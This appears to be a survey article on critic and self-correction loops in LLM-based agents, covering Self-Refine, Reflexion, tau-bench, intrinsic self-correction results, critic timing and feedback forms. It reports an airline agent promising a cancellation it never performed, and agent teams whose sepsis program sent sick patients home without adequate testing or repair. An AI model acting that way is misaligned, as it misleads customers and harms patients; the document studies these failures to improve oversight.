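# Self-correction and critic feedback loops in LLM-based agents

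## Agents, critics and the correction loop

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An LLM-based agent is an LLM that works towards a goal. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a call to a booking system, receives the result as new text, and chooses again until the task ends. These agents now write software, operate websites and deal with customers.

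In a long chain of actions, an agent that misreads a record at its third step may base the next ten steps on that error, and nothing in the basic loop makes it check its earlier work. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore added a component that judges what the agent has done or is about to do and sends back a verdict. This approach is attractive because spotting an error often seems easier than avoiding it, and because the check can work without retraining the model. Some early loops raised scores by tens of points, but a few made the agent perform worse than it did without a check.

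### The parts of the loop

An agent's *trajectory* is the ordered record of its reasoning, actions and observations on one task. A *critic* judges an output or action, and may be the same model under a different prompt, another model, or an ordinary program. Its feedback is a *critique*, which can range from a score to an explanation with a proposed fix. The new output or action that the agent produces in response is a *revision*. A *reflection* is a written lesson that the agent draws from past results and keeps for later use.

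In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its answer using only its own judgment. *External feedback* is evidence from outside the model, such as test results, tool outputs or the state of the environment.

*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (2025) treats feedback as one of an agent's five modules, alongside perception, planning, memory and action. Its example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When Voyager has to smelt iron but has no furnace in its inventory, the feedback module flags the failure. The agent then retrieves a stored skill for making a chest, adapts it to make a furnace, and smelts the iron.

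### One turn, with a ticket that cannot be cancelled

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test environment also written "tau-bench", includes a policy for an agent that answers an airline's customers. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. They can always cancel business tickets. Otherwise, they need travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool does not check these rules, so a call that breaks them goes through.

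One customer in the benchmark has a family emergency and wants to cancel a $128 basic-economy ticket from Charlotte to Phoenix, bought without insurance. The correct outcome is a refusal. With a critic in place, a turn could run as follows:

1. The agent acts by calling the tool that fetches the reservation.
2. It observes the result: basic economy, no insurance, and no other ground for cancelling.
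3. It proposes its next action, a call to the cancellation tool, and the critic judges the proposal against the policy and the record.
4. The critic sends its critique: the booking meets none of the four grounds, so do not cancel, and explain why.
5. The agent revises. It drops the call and drafts a message refusing the request.
6. The critic checks the draft. If the draft passes, the message goes out and the conversation continues; if not, there is another round, usually up to a fixed limit.

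The critic here can be a set of rules instead of a language model. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles clauses of the same airline policy into rules that guard individual tools, and its cancellation rule blocks the call unless at least one of the listed grounds for cancelling applies.

A guard on the tool leaves one gap, because it can't check promises the agent makes without calling the tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) documents this with the same ticket. In one run, the agent promised the customer a cancellation, but the conversation ended before it made the call. The benchmark scored the run as a full success because the database had not changed. A critic that checked only tool calls would also have missed the promise.

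### Revising, redirecting and retrying

Writers use "self-correction" for three different things, and evidence about one of them carries over poorly to the others.

The simplest form of correction is revising an answer. Nobody has acted on the agent's text yet, so the model can rewrite it any number of times. In the ticket case, the agent does this when it redrafts the message to the customer.

Changing the next action within a task is harder because earlier actions have already taken effect. The critic can stop a flight cancellation before the agent makes it, but once the airline has released the seat, the agent has to work from the new situation. Some actions can't be undone.

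Some methods let an agent fail a task, reset the environment and try again with a note about what went wrong. This works in a game or a programming exercise but fits customer service badly, because the customer would have to return with the ticket restored. Yao and colleagues called such methods unrealistic for their benchmark because a real agent has one chance to serve the user. Three of them, Noah Shinn, Karthik Narasimhan and Shunyu Yao, had helped invent the best-known method of this kind a year earlier. An agent could still apply a lesson to the next customer, but the lesson would have to hold for a case the agent has not met, and a wrong lesson would carry over to later customers.

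### Self-Refine

The founding design for revising an answer came in March 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs, each with its own prompt: write, criticise, rewrite. With $M$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $\|$ for joining pieces of text, the procedure is

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \| x), \qquad fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \| x \| y_t),$$
$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t).$$

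In the last line, the prompt for each rewrite includes all earlier drafts and critiques, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops when the critique contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or after four rounds. The method involves no training. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, and the example critiques are specific (they point to a phrase) and actionable (they propose a change). For example, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop, the model criticizes the loop as slow, suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$, and then rewrites the program to use it.

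Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time. GPT-4's score on writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%. Most of the improvement came in the first round or two. Extra attempts alone do not seem to explain it, because human judges preferred the refined output to all four unrefined samples in a set.

The content of the critique mattered a great deal on some tasks. When asked to turn a positive review negative, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. For making code faster, the scores ranged only from 24.8 to 27.5. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures by hand, from the code-speed and maths tasks, and found that the critique caused most of them. It put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed a wrong fix in 61%. The rewriting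 step applied good advice incorrectly in only 6%.

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the design is still used. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies it as test-time scaling, the practice of using more computation after training to produce an answer.

### ALFWorld and Reflexion

The other founding design was developed for tasks with many steps and tested mainly in ALFWorld. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned a set of simulated household chores into text. The agent reads that it is in the middle of a room, sees a list of furniture, and receives a goal such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. It chooses from a short list of commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), one of many later works to use the environment, lists ten, including go to, take, open,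 heat and clean. There are six types of task, and the usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not appear in the training set. When a command fails, the reply is often just "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent that always picks the most likely command tends to repeat the failed one, because the reply gives it no information it can use.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) builds the correction loop from three components. An Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory. An Evaluator scores the trajectory, often only as pass or fail. A Self-Reflection model then reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson in plain language. The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three entries, the environment resets, and the Actor tries again with the memory in its prompt. The cycle ends when the Evaluator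 accepts an attempt or the Actor reaches the attempt limit.

The best Evaluator in ALFWorld was a handwritten rule. It classed an attempt as stuck if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 consecutive trials. The comparison agent, which had the same resets but no written lessons, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. So the lessons, or something that came with them, produced improvement that retrying alone did not.

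One published example shows what a lesson contains. The agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands, but picks up the mug, goes to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp first. On the second trial it goes to desk 1, still picks up the mug first, then switches on the lamp and succeeds. The diagnosis was doubtful, but the reflection was useful because it recorded where the lamp was.

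Reflexion had limits from the start. Shinn and colleagues stopped testing it on WebShop, a simulated online store, after four trials without improvement, and it did not improve a weaker open model's results on programming problems. Developers still build on the design. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements it with a memory of at most three lessons.

### Which gains needed a signal from outside

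The two designs differ in how they learn that an attempt has failed, and the reported gains follow that difference closely.

| Work | Task | Without loop → with loop (%) | What marked an attempt as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Dialogue replies, GPT-4 | 25.4 → 74.6 | The model's own judgment |
| Madaan and colleagues | School maths, GPT-3.5 | 64.1 → 64.1 | The model's own judgment |
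| Madaan and colleagues | School maths, GPT-3.5 | 64.1 → 68.9 | The known answers |
| Shinn and colleagues | HotPotQA (questions across several Wikipedia articles), GPT-4 with search | 39 → 51 | The known answers |
| Shinn and colleagues | HumanEval (Python functions), GPT-4 | 80.1 → 91.0 | Tests that the model wrote and a computer ran |
| Shinn and colleagues | MBPP (Python functions), GPT-4 | 80.1 → 77.1 | Tests that the model wrote and a computer ran |
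| Shinn and colleagues | 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 | 60 → 52 | The model's own judgment, with the tests removed |

When the loop had no outside signal, most of the large gains came in tasks where quality is a matter of preference. The main exception was writing a sentence with given words, which was scored by automatically checking that the words appeared. The preference scores deserve some caution because the human judges were the researchers (though they did not know which output was which) and GPT-4 did part of the judging. In maths, where an answer is right or wrong, the same loop brought almost no improvement. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems.

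In the second maths run and on HotPotQA, the loop also used the known answers to choose which attempts to rework. It reworked only those already marked wrong, so it could not spoil a correct answer and the score could only rise. These results show that a model can sometimes fix an answer once it learns that the answer is wrong. They are weak evidence of how well a deployed agent would correct itself, because nobody has the correct answers to check it against. ALFWorld is closer to real use because the stuck-detection rule needs only what the agent can observe, although the environment itself reports when a task is complete.

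In the programming tasks, feedback comes partly from the model, which guesses what the correct outputs should be, and partly from real execution, which compares the program's outputs with those guesses. The loop therefore depends on accurate guesses. Of the HumanEval programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong; for MBPP the figure was 16.3%, and there the loop lowered the score. Without the tests, the agent could not tell when to stop and damaged working code, which is early evidence for the later doubts about intrinsic self-correction. Running the tests without writing a reflection left the Rust score at 60%, while doing both raised it to 68%, so on those problems the agent needed both the test results and an explanation of them.

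### τ-bench and its simulated customers

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test what ALFWorld leaves out: rules, and a person on the other side. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools that read or change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The reward is

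$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0,1\},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final database matches the single correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues warned that a run can earn full reward and still break the policy, and the promised cancellation is a case of it.

τ-bench introduced pass^k, a measure of consistency defined as the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent tries at a task. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. An agent with six successes in eight trials scores 0.75 for $k = 1$ and 15/28, about 0.54, for $k = 2$. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models tested, passed 61% of retail tasks on a single try and under 25% on all eight tries.

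The airline half of τ-bench is a better test than the retail half for critics that check rule-following. Removing the policy document cut GPT-4o's airline score from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only 4.4 points because common sense mostly suffices there. A critic given only the rules would still miss many errors. Of 36 retail failures that the researchers examined, 55% came from wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, and 25% came from the wrong kind of decision.

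Scores have since risen substantially. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The telecom tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a successor in which the simulated customer also has tools and the agent must guide their use. Part of the rise may reflect better tests, since Sierra has also corrected many of the original tasks. Either way, when an agent already succeeds four times in five, a critic has fewer failures to correct and more chances to turn a success into a failure. A newer domain, in which the agent must find the rules in a large knowledge base, was far harder, and Sierra reported that the best model in early March 2026 passed 25.5% of its tasks on the first try.

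All these scores depend on a simulated customer, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that it is an unreliable stand-in for a human one. This customer is one kind of simulated user, a language model that plays a person who clicks, rates, buys or converses. Researchers use simulated users to test or train another system. That system is often a recommender, which ranks items such as films or products for a given user, and the simulated user's clicks and ratings serve as the critique.

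## What evidence a critic judges by

In the early correction loops, gains on right-or-wrong questions came mostly when something outside the model marked an attempt as wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the gain remained without that signal, a setting it called intrinsic self-correction. The same loop was run with and without the known answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for at most two rounds. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA, this time without search.

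| Model and task | First answer (%) | Known answers guide the retries (%) | Unaided, after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

As in the earlier experiments, the known answers kept the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. They also narrowed the choice in CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, because a model that learns its pick is wrong has only four left.

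When GPT-3.5 reviewed its maths answers without being told whether they were correct, it kept them about three times in four. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to an incomplete first prompt. The task was to write a sentence using given words, and the critique prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. With the original prompts, the loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any critique, and the loop then lowered the score to 75.1.

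*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) attributes the losses to the set-up. An instruction such as "find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems, and the paper shows GPT-3.5 abandoning a correct answer in response. Liu and colleagues instead asked neutrally for a check and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions then rose from 75.92% to 76.00% (one more correct answer) when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% (seven more) when it gave its reasons first.

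Their explanation also doesn't account for some of the losses. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 64.0% to 36.5% on the same kind of question, even though that run already used zero temperature and a prompt with the words "could be either correct or incorrect".

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the conflicting results by checking whether each experiment's loop could be run without knowing the correct answers, and whether the first answer was the best the model could have given with the same resources. It found no major study that met both conditions and showed a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. Correction did work where reliable external feedback was available. The main limit on self-correction was that models could not reliably produce good feedback,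 though they could use it.

Errors were therefore easier to spot than to avoid only in tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

### Programs and tests

A program gives the firmest evidence because its output does not depend on anyone's judgment, but it may establish only a narrow point. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measured the value of such evidence by running the same loop with and without tools. For maths, the model wrote a short Python program and received the error message or computed value before deciding whether to revise. For factual questions, it searched Google and read up to 400 characters of the top page. For offensive text, it received a toxicity score from Perspective API. Without tools, the model had to supply the evidence itself.

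| Task, with ChatGPT | Tool | No correction (%) | Correction without the tool (%) | Correction with the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Python | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (maths) | Python | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | Python | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AmbigNQ (facts) | Google | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | Google | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Google | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
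| Toxic text (lower is better) | Perspective | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

In maths, the interpreter added only one or two points to the model's score. With an older model, text-davinci-003, the correction loop lowered the SVAMP score by 3.3 points with or without the interpreter. Running a program shows whether it crashes or produces an absurd number, but not whether it answers the question.

A test gives better evidence than just running the code, because it pairs an input with the output the task requires. But whoever writes the test has to know that output. In Reflexion the model had to guess it, which is why the loop made results worse on MBPP.

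### Tool results

Search helped more on two of the three sets of factual questions, since a web page can supply a fact that the model lacks. The comparison flatters correction, though. As Kamoi and colleagues pointed out, a model that may search in order to correct an answer could have searched before giving it. (Code is different, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.)

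Gou and colleagues also ran a fairer version of the experiment, in which the first answer came from ReAct, a method that searches while it works. Correction then raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference in five of six combinations of model and question set. The largest rise was from 63.7% to 75.5%, on TriviaQA with ChatGPT, but most of it made up for the lower score with ReAct, since ChatGPT had scored 72.9% without any search.

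Even with search, the critic was far from perfect. Using the known answers to choose which outputs to correct raised ChatGPT's score on AmbigNQ further, from 62.0% to 69.6%.

The toxicity result is the most dramatic, but it is also the hardest to interpret because Perspective both supplied the critique and measured the outcome. The loop continued until the score fell below 10% or the rounds ran out. The experiment therefore shows that a model can rewrite text to lower its Perspective score, but not whether readers would find the text less offensive.

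### The state of the environment

An agent can check the effects of its actions, such as changes to the rows in an airline's database, the objects in a room, or the behavior of a finished program. This evidence is reliable, but it helps only if someone checks it, and it covers only what the environment records. For instance, the airline agent's false promise of a cancellation left no trace in the database.

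In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the 27 cases needed for the safety goal means spending at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to give up.

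Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of nine agents on the same model, in which a project manager split the work and eight coders each built a part. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with two less capable models.

According to the transcripts, teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real patient data, so they noticed less often that it was sending sick people home. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair accounted for 84% of the gap. Another Claude model labeled these behaviors knowing how each run had ended, which could have biased the labels, although it had to quote the transcript for each one.

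### Another model's opinion

Adding critics to the teams did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat brought only a partial improvement with two of the models.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the assembled program and could change any file. With this remedy, the sepsis teams matched single agents. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, teams came within a few points of a single agent, except with Opus 4.6, where they stayed 8 points behind. Naming a safety lead without writing the specification worked unevenly across models.

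A reviewer in these teams could approve one coder's part or send it back, while the lead had to examine the coders' combined work and could fix it. That probably explains much of the difference. The specification seems to have worked differently, because it barely changed how often teams tested anything. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious.

A program that treats every patient catches every case, but it also treats patients who don't need it. The remedy moved teams towards safety, so their scores don't necessarily show that their programs got better.

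The reviewers were also copies of the coders, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give a reason to expect little from copies. They studied 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Their main measure, verifier gain, is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct}).$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that the checker accepts are right, retrying until the checker accepts an answer should raise accuracy by 15 points.

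Accuracy improved most when a model from another family checked the answers, and least when a model checked its own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Self-checking helped less partly because a strong model starts from high accuracy and has little room to improve, but that does not explain why it accepts wrong answers. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers when checking themselves or models from their own family, and slightly fewer when checking models from other families.

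A separate model helps most where checking is easier than solving, as in Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths. It helps less on questions of fact, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Lu and colleagues tested finished answers to single questions, so the results may not fully apply to an agent's long trajectory.

Copies of a model do not become independent by debating each other. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate school maths problems and measured 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote without debate, over the same number of answers, reached 88.2%.

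### The model's own second look

A model reviewing its own work shares its knowledge and habits with the author, and usually the whole conversation too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated one part of this by planting the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Tsui defined the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

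The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. These models often had the knowledge to fix the error but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

However, planted errors probably exaggerate the problem. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

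Running the critic in a fresh session removes the shared conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts. The study scored each kind of review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session.

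The fresh session's advantage was statistically significant only over the second review, and the fresh session still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors. Song left out one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. If that run had been included, the advantage over the single review would also have been significant. The study gives a reason not to review twice in the same session, but little reason to prefer a fresh session to a single review.

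Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much of their checking along the way. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed a number, an operation or a phrase early in a model's solution and let the model continue. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 96% without the change. The three smallest models solved 9% to 12%.

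Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, which may be because they already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### When the question contains its own check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found large gains from having a model review its own answer when the question contains what is needed to check it. Their clearest case was SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but can be checked by substituting them into the formula. Review raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

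On SAT, the second look changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On hard reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that figure reached 13.25%, with the worst result coming from Haiku on multiple-choice reasoning. Haiku initially answered 35% of the questions correctly, then changed more than a third of those answers to wrong ones and corrected about as many others. In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no single correct answer, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

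Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how checkable each part of a hard reasoning benchmark was. Gains tended to be larger on the more checkable parts (a rank correlation of 0.65). They did not compare the second look with a vote over several fresh answers, so the results don't show whether a second look was the best use of the extra work.

A model can fail to correct itself because it does not notice the error, cannot find it, or cannot fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The last column below covers attempts in which the model also received its own guess about which step was wrong.

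| Model | First answers right | Errors | Noticed | Fixed unaided | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

The two weaker models fixed a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek did, by factors of 1.6 and 1.7. Li attributes this to "error depth", meaning that strong models rarely make arithmetic mistakes, so their remaining errors are deeper ones that come from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

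These data barely support the idea, though it is plausible. DeepSeek fixed five of its 30 errors, and three more fixes would have put it level with GPT-3.5. Its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, contains all of GPT-3.5's, 20% to 34%. The models also labeled their own error types, and DeepSeek's labels cannot cover all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to the 44% that Li gives for misread problems. Claude 3 Haiku fits the explanation badly, since 63% of its errors were of the supposedly deep kinds, yet it fixed the largest share.

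Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed more errors with a hint than without one. Li retried only wrong answers, so the experiment does not show how many right answers the same prompts would have made wrong. It also does not show whether GPT-3.5 noticed errors or just called most solutions wrong. Still, Claude noticed 10% of its errors but fixed 29%, so solving a problem again can repair an answer even when the model has not noticed the error.

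*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani et al., 2026) introduces Self-Thought, a method in which the model restates the task as a template that lists its variables, constraints and problem type, a step called task abstraction, and then solves the task again using the template. In the Game of 24, which asks for a way to turn four numbers into 24 with basic arithmetic, Self-Thought raised GPT-4o mini's score from 39% to 88%. About 51% of the answers went from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. Self-Refine and Reflexion both lowered the score to about 26%.

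The gains were smaller for reasoning models. With DeepSeek-R1, Self-Thought corrected 12% of the Game of 24 answers but turned 11% from right to wrong. Some of the other percentages are based on very few problems. GPT-4o mini's rise from 20% to 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, amounts to three problems out of 30.

Self-Thought spells out constraints that the task already contains and adds no new facts. In the Game of 24, those constraints are enough to check an answer. The objection about weak first prompts also applies here, since a model could write the template before its first answer. A gain over a first answer written without the template may therefore come mostly from better preparation rather than correction.

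In a variant called Distil-Thought, a larger model writes a template for a smaller one, which Rahmani and colleagues call task distillation. They report that this improved the scores of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, by an average of 155%. This is no longer intrinsic self-correction, because the small model uses a stronger model's interpretation of the task.

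## When the critic checks and how its verdict reaches the agent

A critic can check before an action runs, after it runs, or once the whole attempt is over. The timing affects what evidence the critic has and what the agent can still change.

### What each check can still save

In the ticket case, only a check before the cancellation call keeps the booking intact, because the tool does not enforce the policy. *RubricRefine* (2026), which presents a method for checking an agent's code before it runs, describes the same problem in other tools, where code that calls the wrong tool or uses invented values often finishes without an error.

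A critic that checks an action before it runs has less evidence, because there is no result yet. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) has a model write a checklist for judging a coding agent's next action, and instructs the model not to treat a predicted result as an observed one. In the ticket case, the missing result matters little because the agent has already fetched the reservation and the critic can see that the reservation has no insurance.

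Only some actions need an early check. The method in *Think Before You Act* (2026) checks hand-offs and calls that change something, such as a booking or a cancellation, and lets lookups run unchecked. Ordinary code checks whatever the tool records can establish, and a language model judges questions that depend on the conversation. Checking selectively saves work, but like any guard on tool calls, the method misses false promises to the customer.

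An early check can also catch the right action at the wrong time. In one τ-bench retail task, the agent should verify the maximum zoom, get the customer's confirmation and ask how the customer wants to pay before it exchanges an item. The critic in *CAST* (2026) flagged an exchange that came too soon and proposed a correction.

After an action has run, the critic can compare the agent's reading of the result with the result itself. This works well for lookups. If the agent mistakes a basic-economy ticket for a business one, the critic can point to the record and no harm is done. But after a wrongful cancellation, the agent can only admit the mistake and perhaps rebook the seat, if it is still free.

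*Gecko* (2026) avoids part of this trade-off by running the agent's tool calls in a simulated environment first. A judge model then compares the calls and their results with a checklist and returns the failed items in one short message. The wrongful cancellation would happen only in the simulation, but the check's reliability depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system.

At the end of the attempt, the critic has the whole trajectory, including any such promise. The airline could still contact the customer, and the agent could save a reflection for later cases. If the system allows it, the critic can also roll the database back to an earlier step, though the customer will already have read the agent's messages.

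### What the agent receives

A verdict can take several forms, and each leaves the agent with different work to do. For the ticket, they might look like this:

| Form of verdict | What the agent receives | What it must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An error: the cancellation did not run | What was wrong and what to do instead |
| Bare warning | A note that the cancellation may be a mistake | Whether to go ahead anyway |
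| Undone action | The situation as it was before the action, perhaps with no message | That anything went wrong |
| Explanation naming the faulty part | A statement that the booking meets none of the four grounds | What to do instead |
| Proposed replacement step | A drafted refusal to send to the customer | Whether the draft is right, if it has a choice |

Real systems combine these forms. In *Think Before You Act*, the system discards a flagged call, and the agent proposes another with temporary feedback in its prompt. This can repeat up to a fixed number of revisions.

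Where the critic's verdict is placed can matter as much as its content. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested Reasoning Inception, a method that puts the verdict into the agent's reasoning. Before the agent's turn, a separate model reads the conversation. If it finds an ambiguous or unsupported request, it writes a recovery plan, which the system inserts as if it were the agent's first thought. The method doesn't change the agent's model or standing instructions.

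The test used 98 τ-bench tasks, altered so that each conversation began with a faulty request. Inserting the plan worked better than adding recovery instructions to the agent's standing prompt or running one round of Self-Refine. The comparison with no intervention is less informative. Success on ambiguous requests required the agent to file an internal error report, a step Kim and colleagues had added to the benchmark, so the unaided agent scored almost zero on them. Because every conversation contained a faulty request, the test also could not measure how the method affects conversations without one.

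The inserted plans worked when they required a tool, such as the one for filing a report. Plans that required the agent to open its reply with an apology had a 0% success rate, because the agent ignored them and followed its standing instructions.

### A block that names the invented value

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a critique should name the faulty part. It studies tool calls containing values the user never gave or implied. For example, a user asks a phone assistant to turn on power saving without choosing a mode, and the agent fills in "medium". The call runs without an error because "medium" is a valid setting.

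The Latent Critic is a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's model, whose original weights stay fixed. While the model writes a tool call, the extra weights process the same text and amplify signs in the model's internal activity that a value lacks support. After the call is complete, the critic writes a short verdict that the call is fine, the tool is wrong, or a named parameter is "ungrounded". The training labels came from a simulated user that kept a hidden list of the details it had already revealed.

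To test whether internal signals help, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a text-only judge of similar size on the same examples. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a call with an invented value above a call without one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the agent model Qwen3-4B, the Latent Critic scored 0.966 and the judge 0.915. On tasks from a different collection, they scored 0.925 and 0.884. With a second agent model, both detectors did poorly on that collection (0.649 and 0.630), so access to the model's internals does not guarantee much of an advantage.

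The next experiment kept the Latent Critic as the detector and changed only the message sent when the system blocked a call. The generic message gave "hallucination", meaning an invented value, as the reason for the block, and the specific message also named the parameter.

| 500 tasks, Qwen3-4B | No critic | Generic block | Block naming the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed values that were correct (%) | 49.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
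| Required values that the agent executed correctly (%) | 54.8 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| Correct calls blocked by mistake (%) | – | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Runs with a block in which the agent recovered (%) | – | 23.9 | 37.0 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 16.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 |

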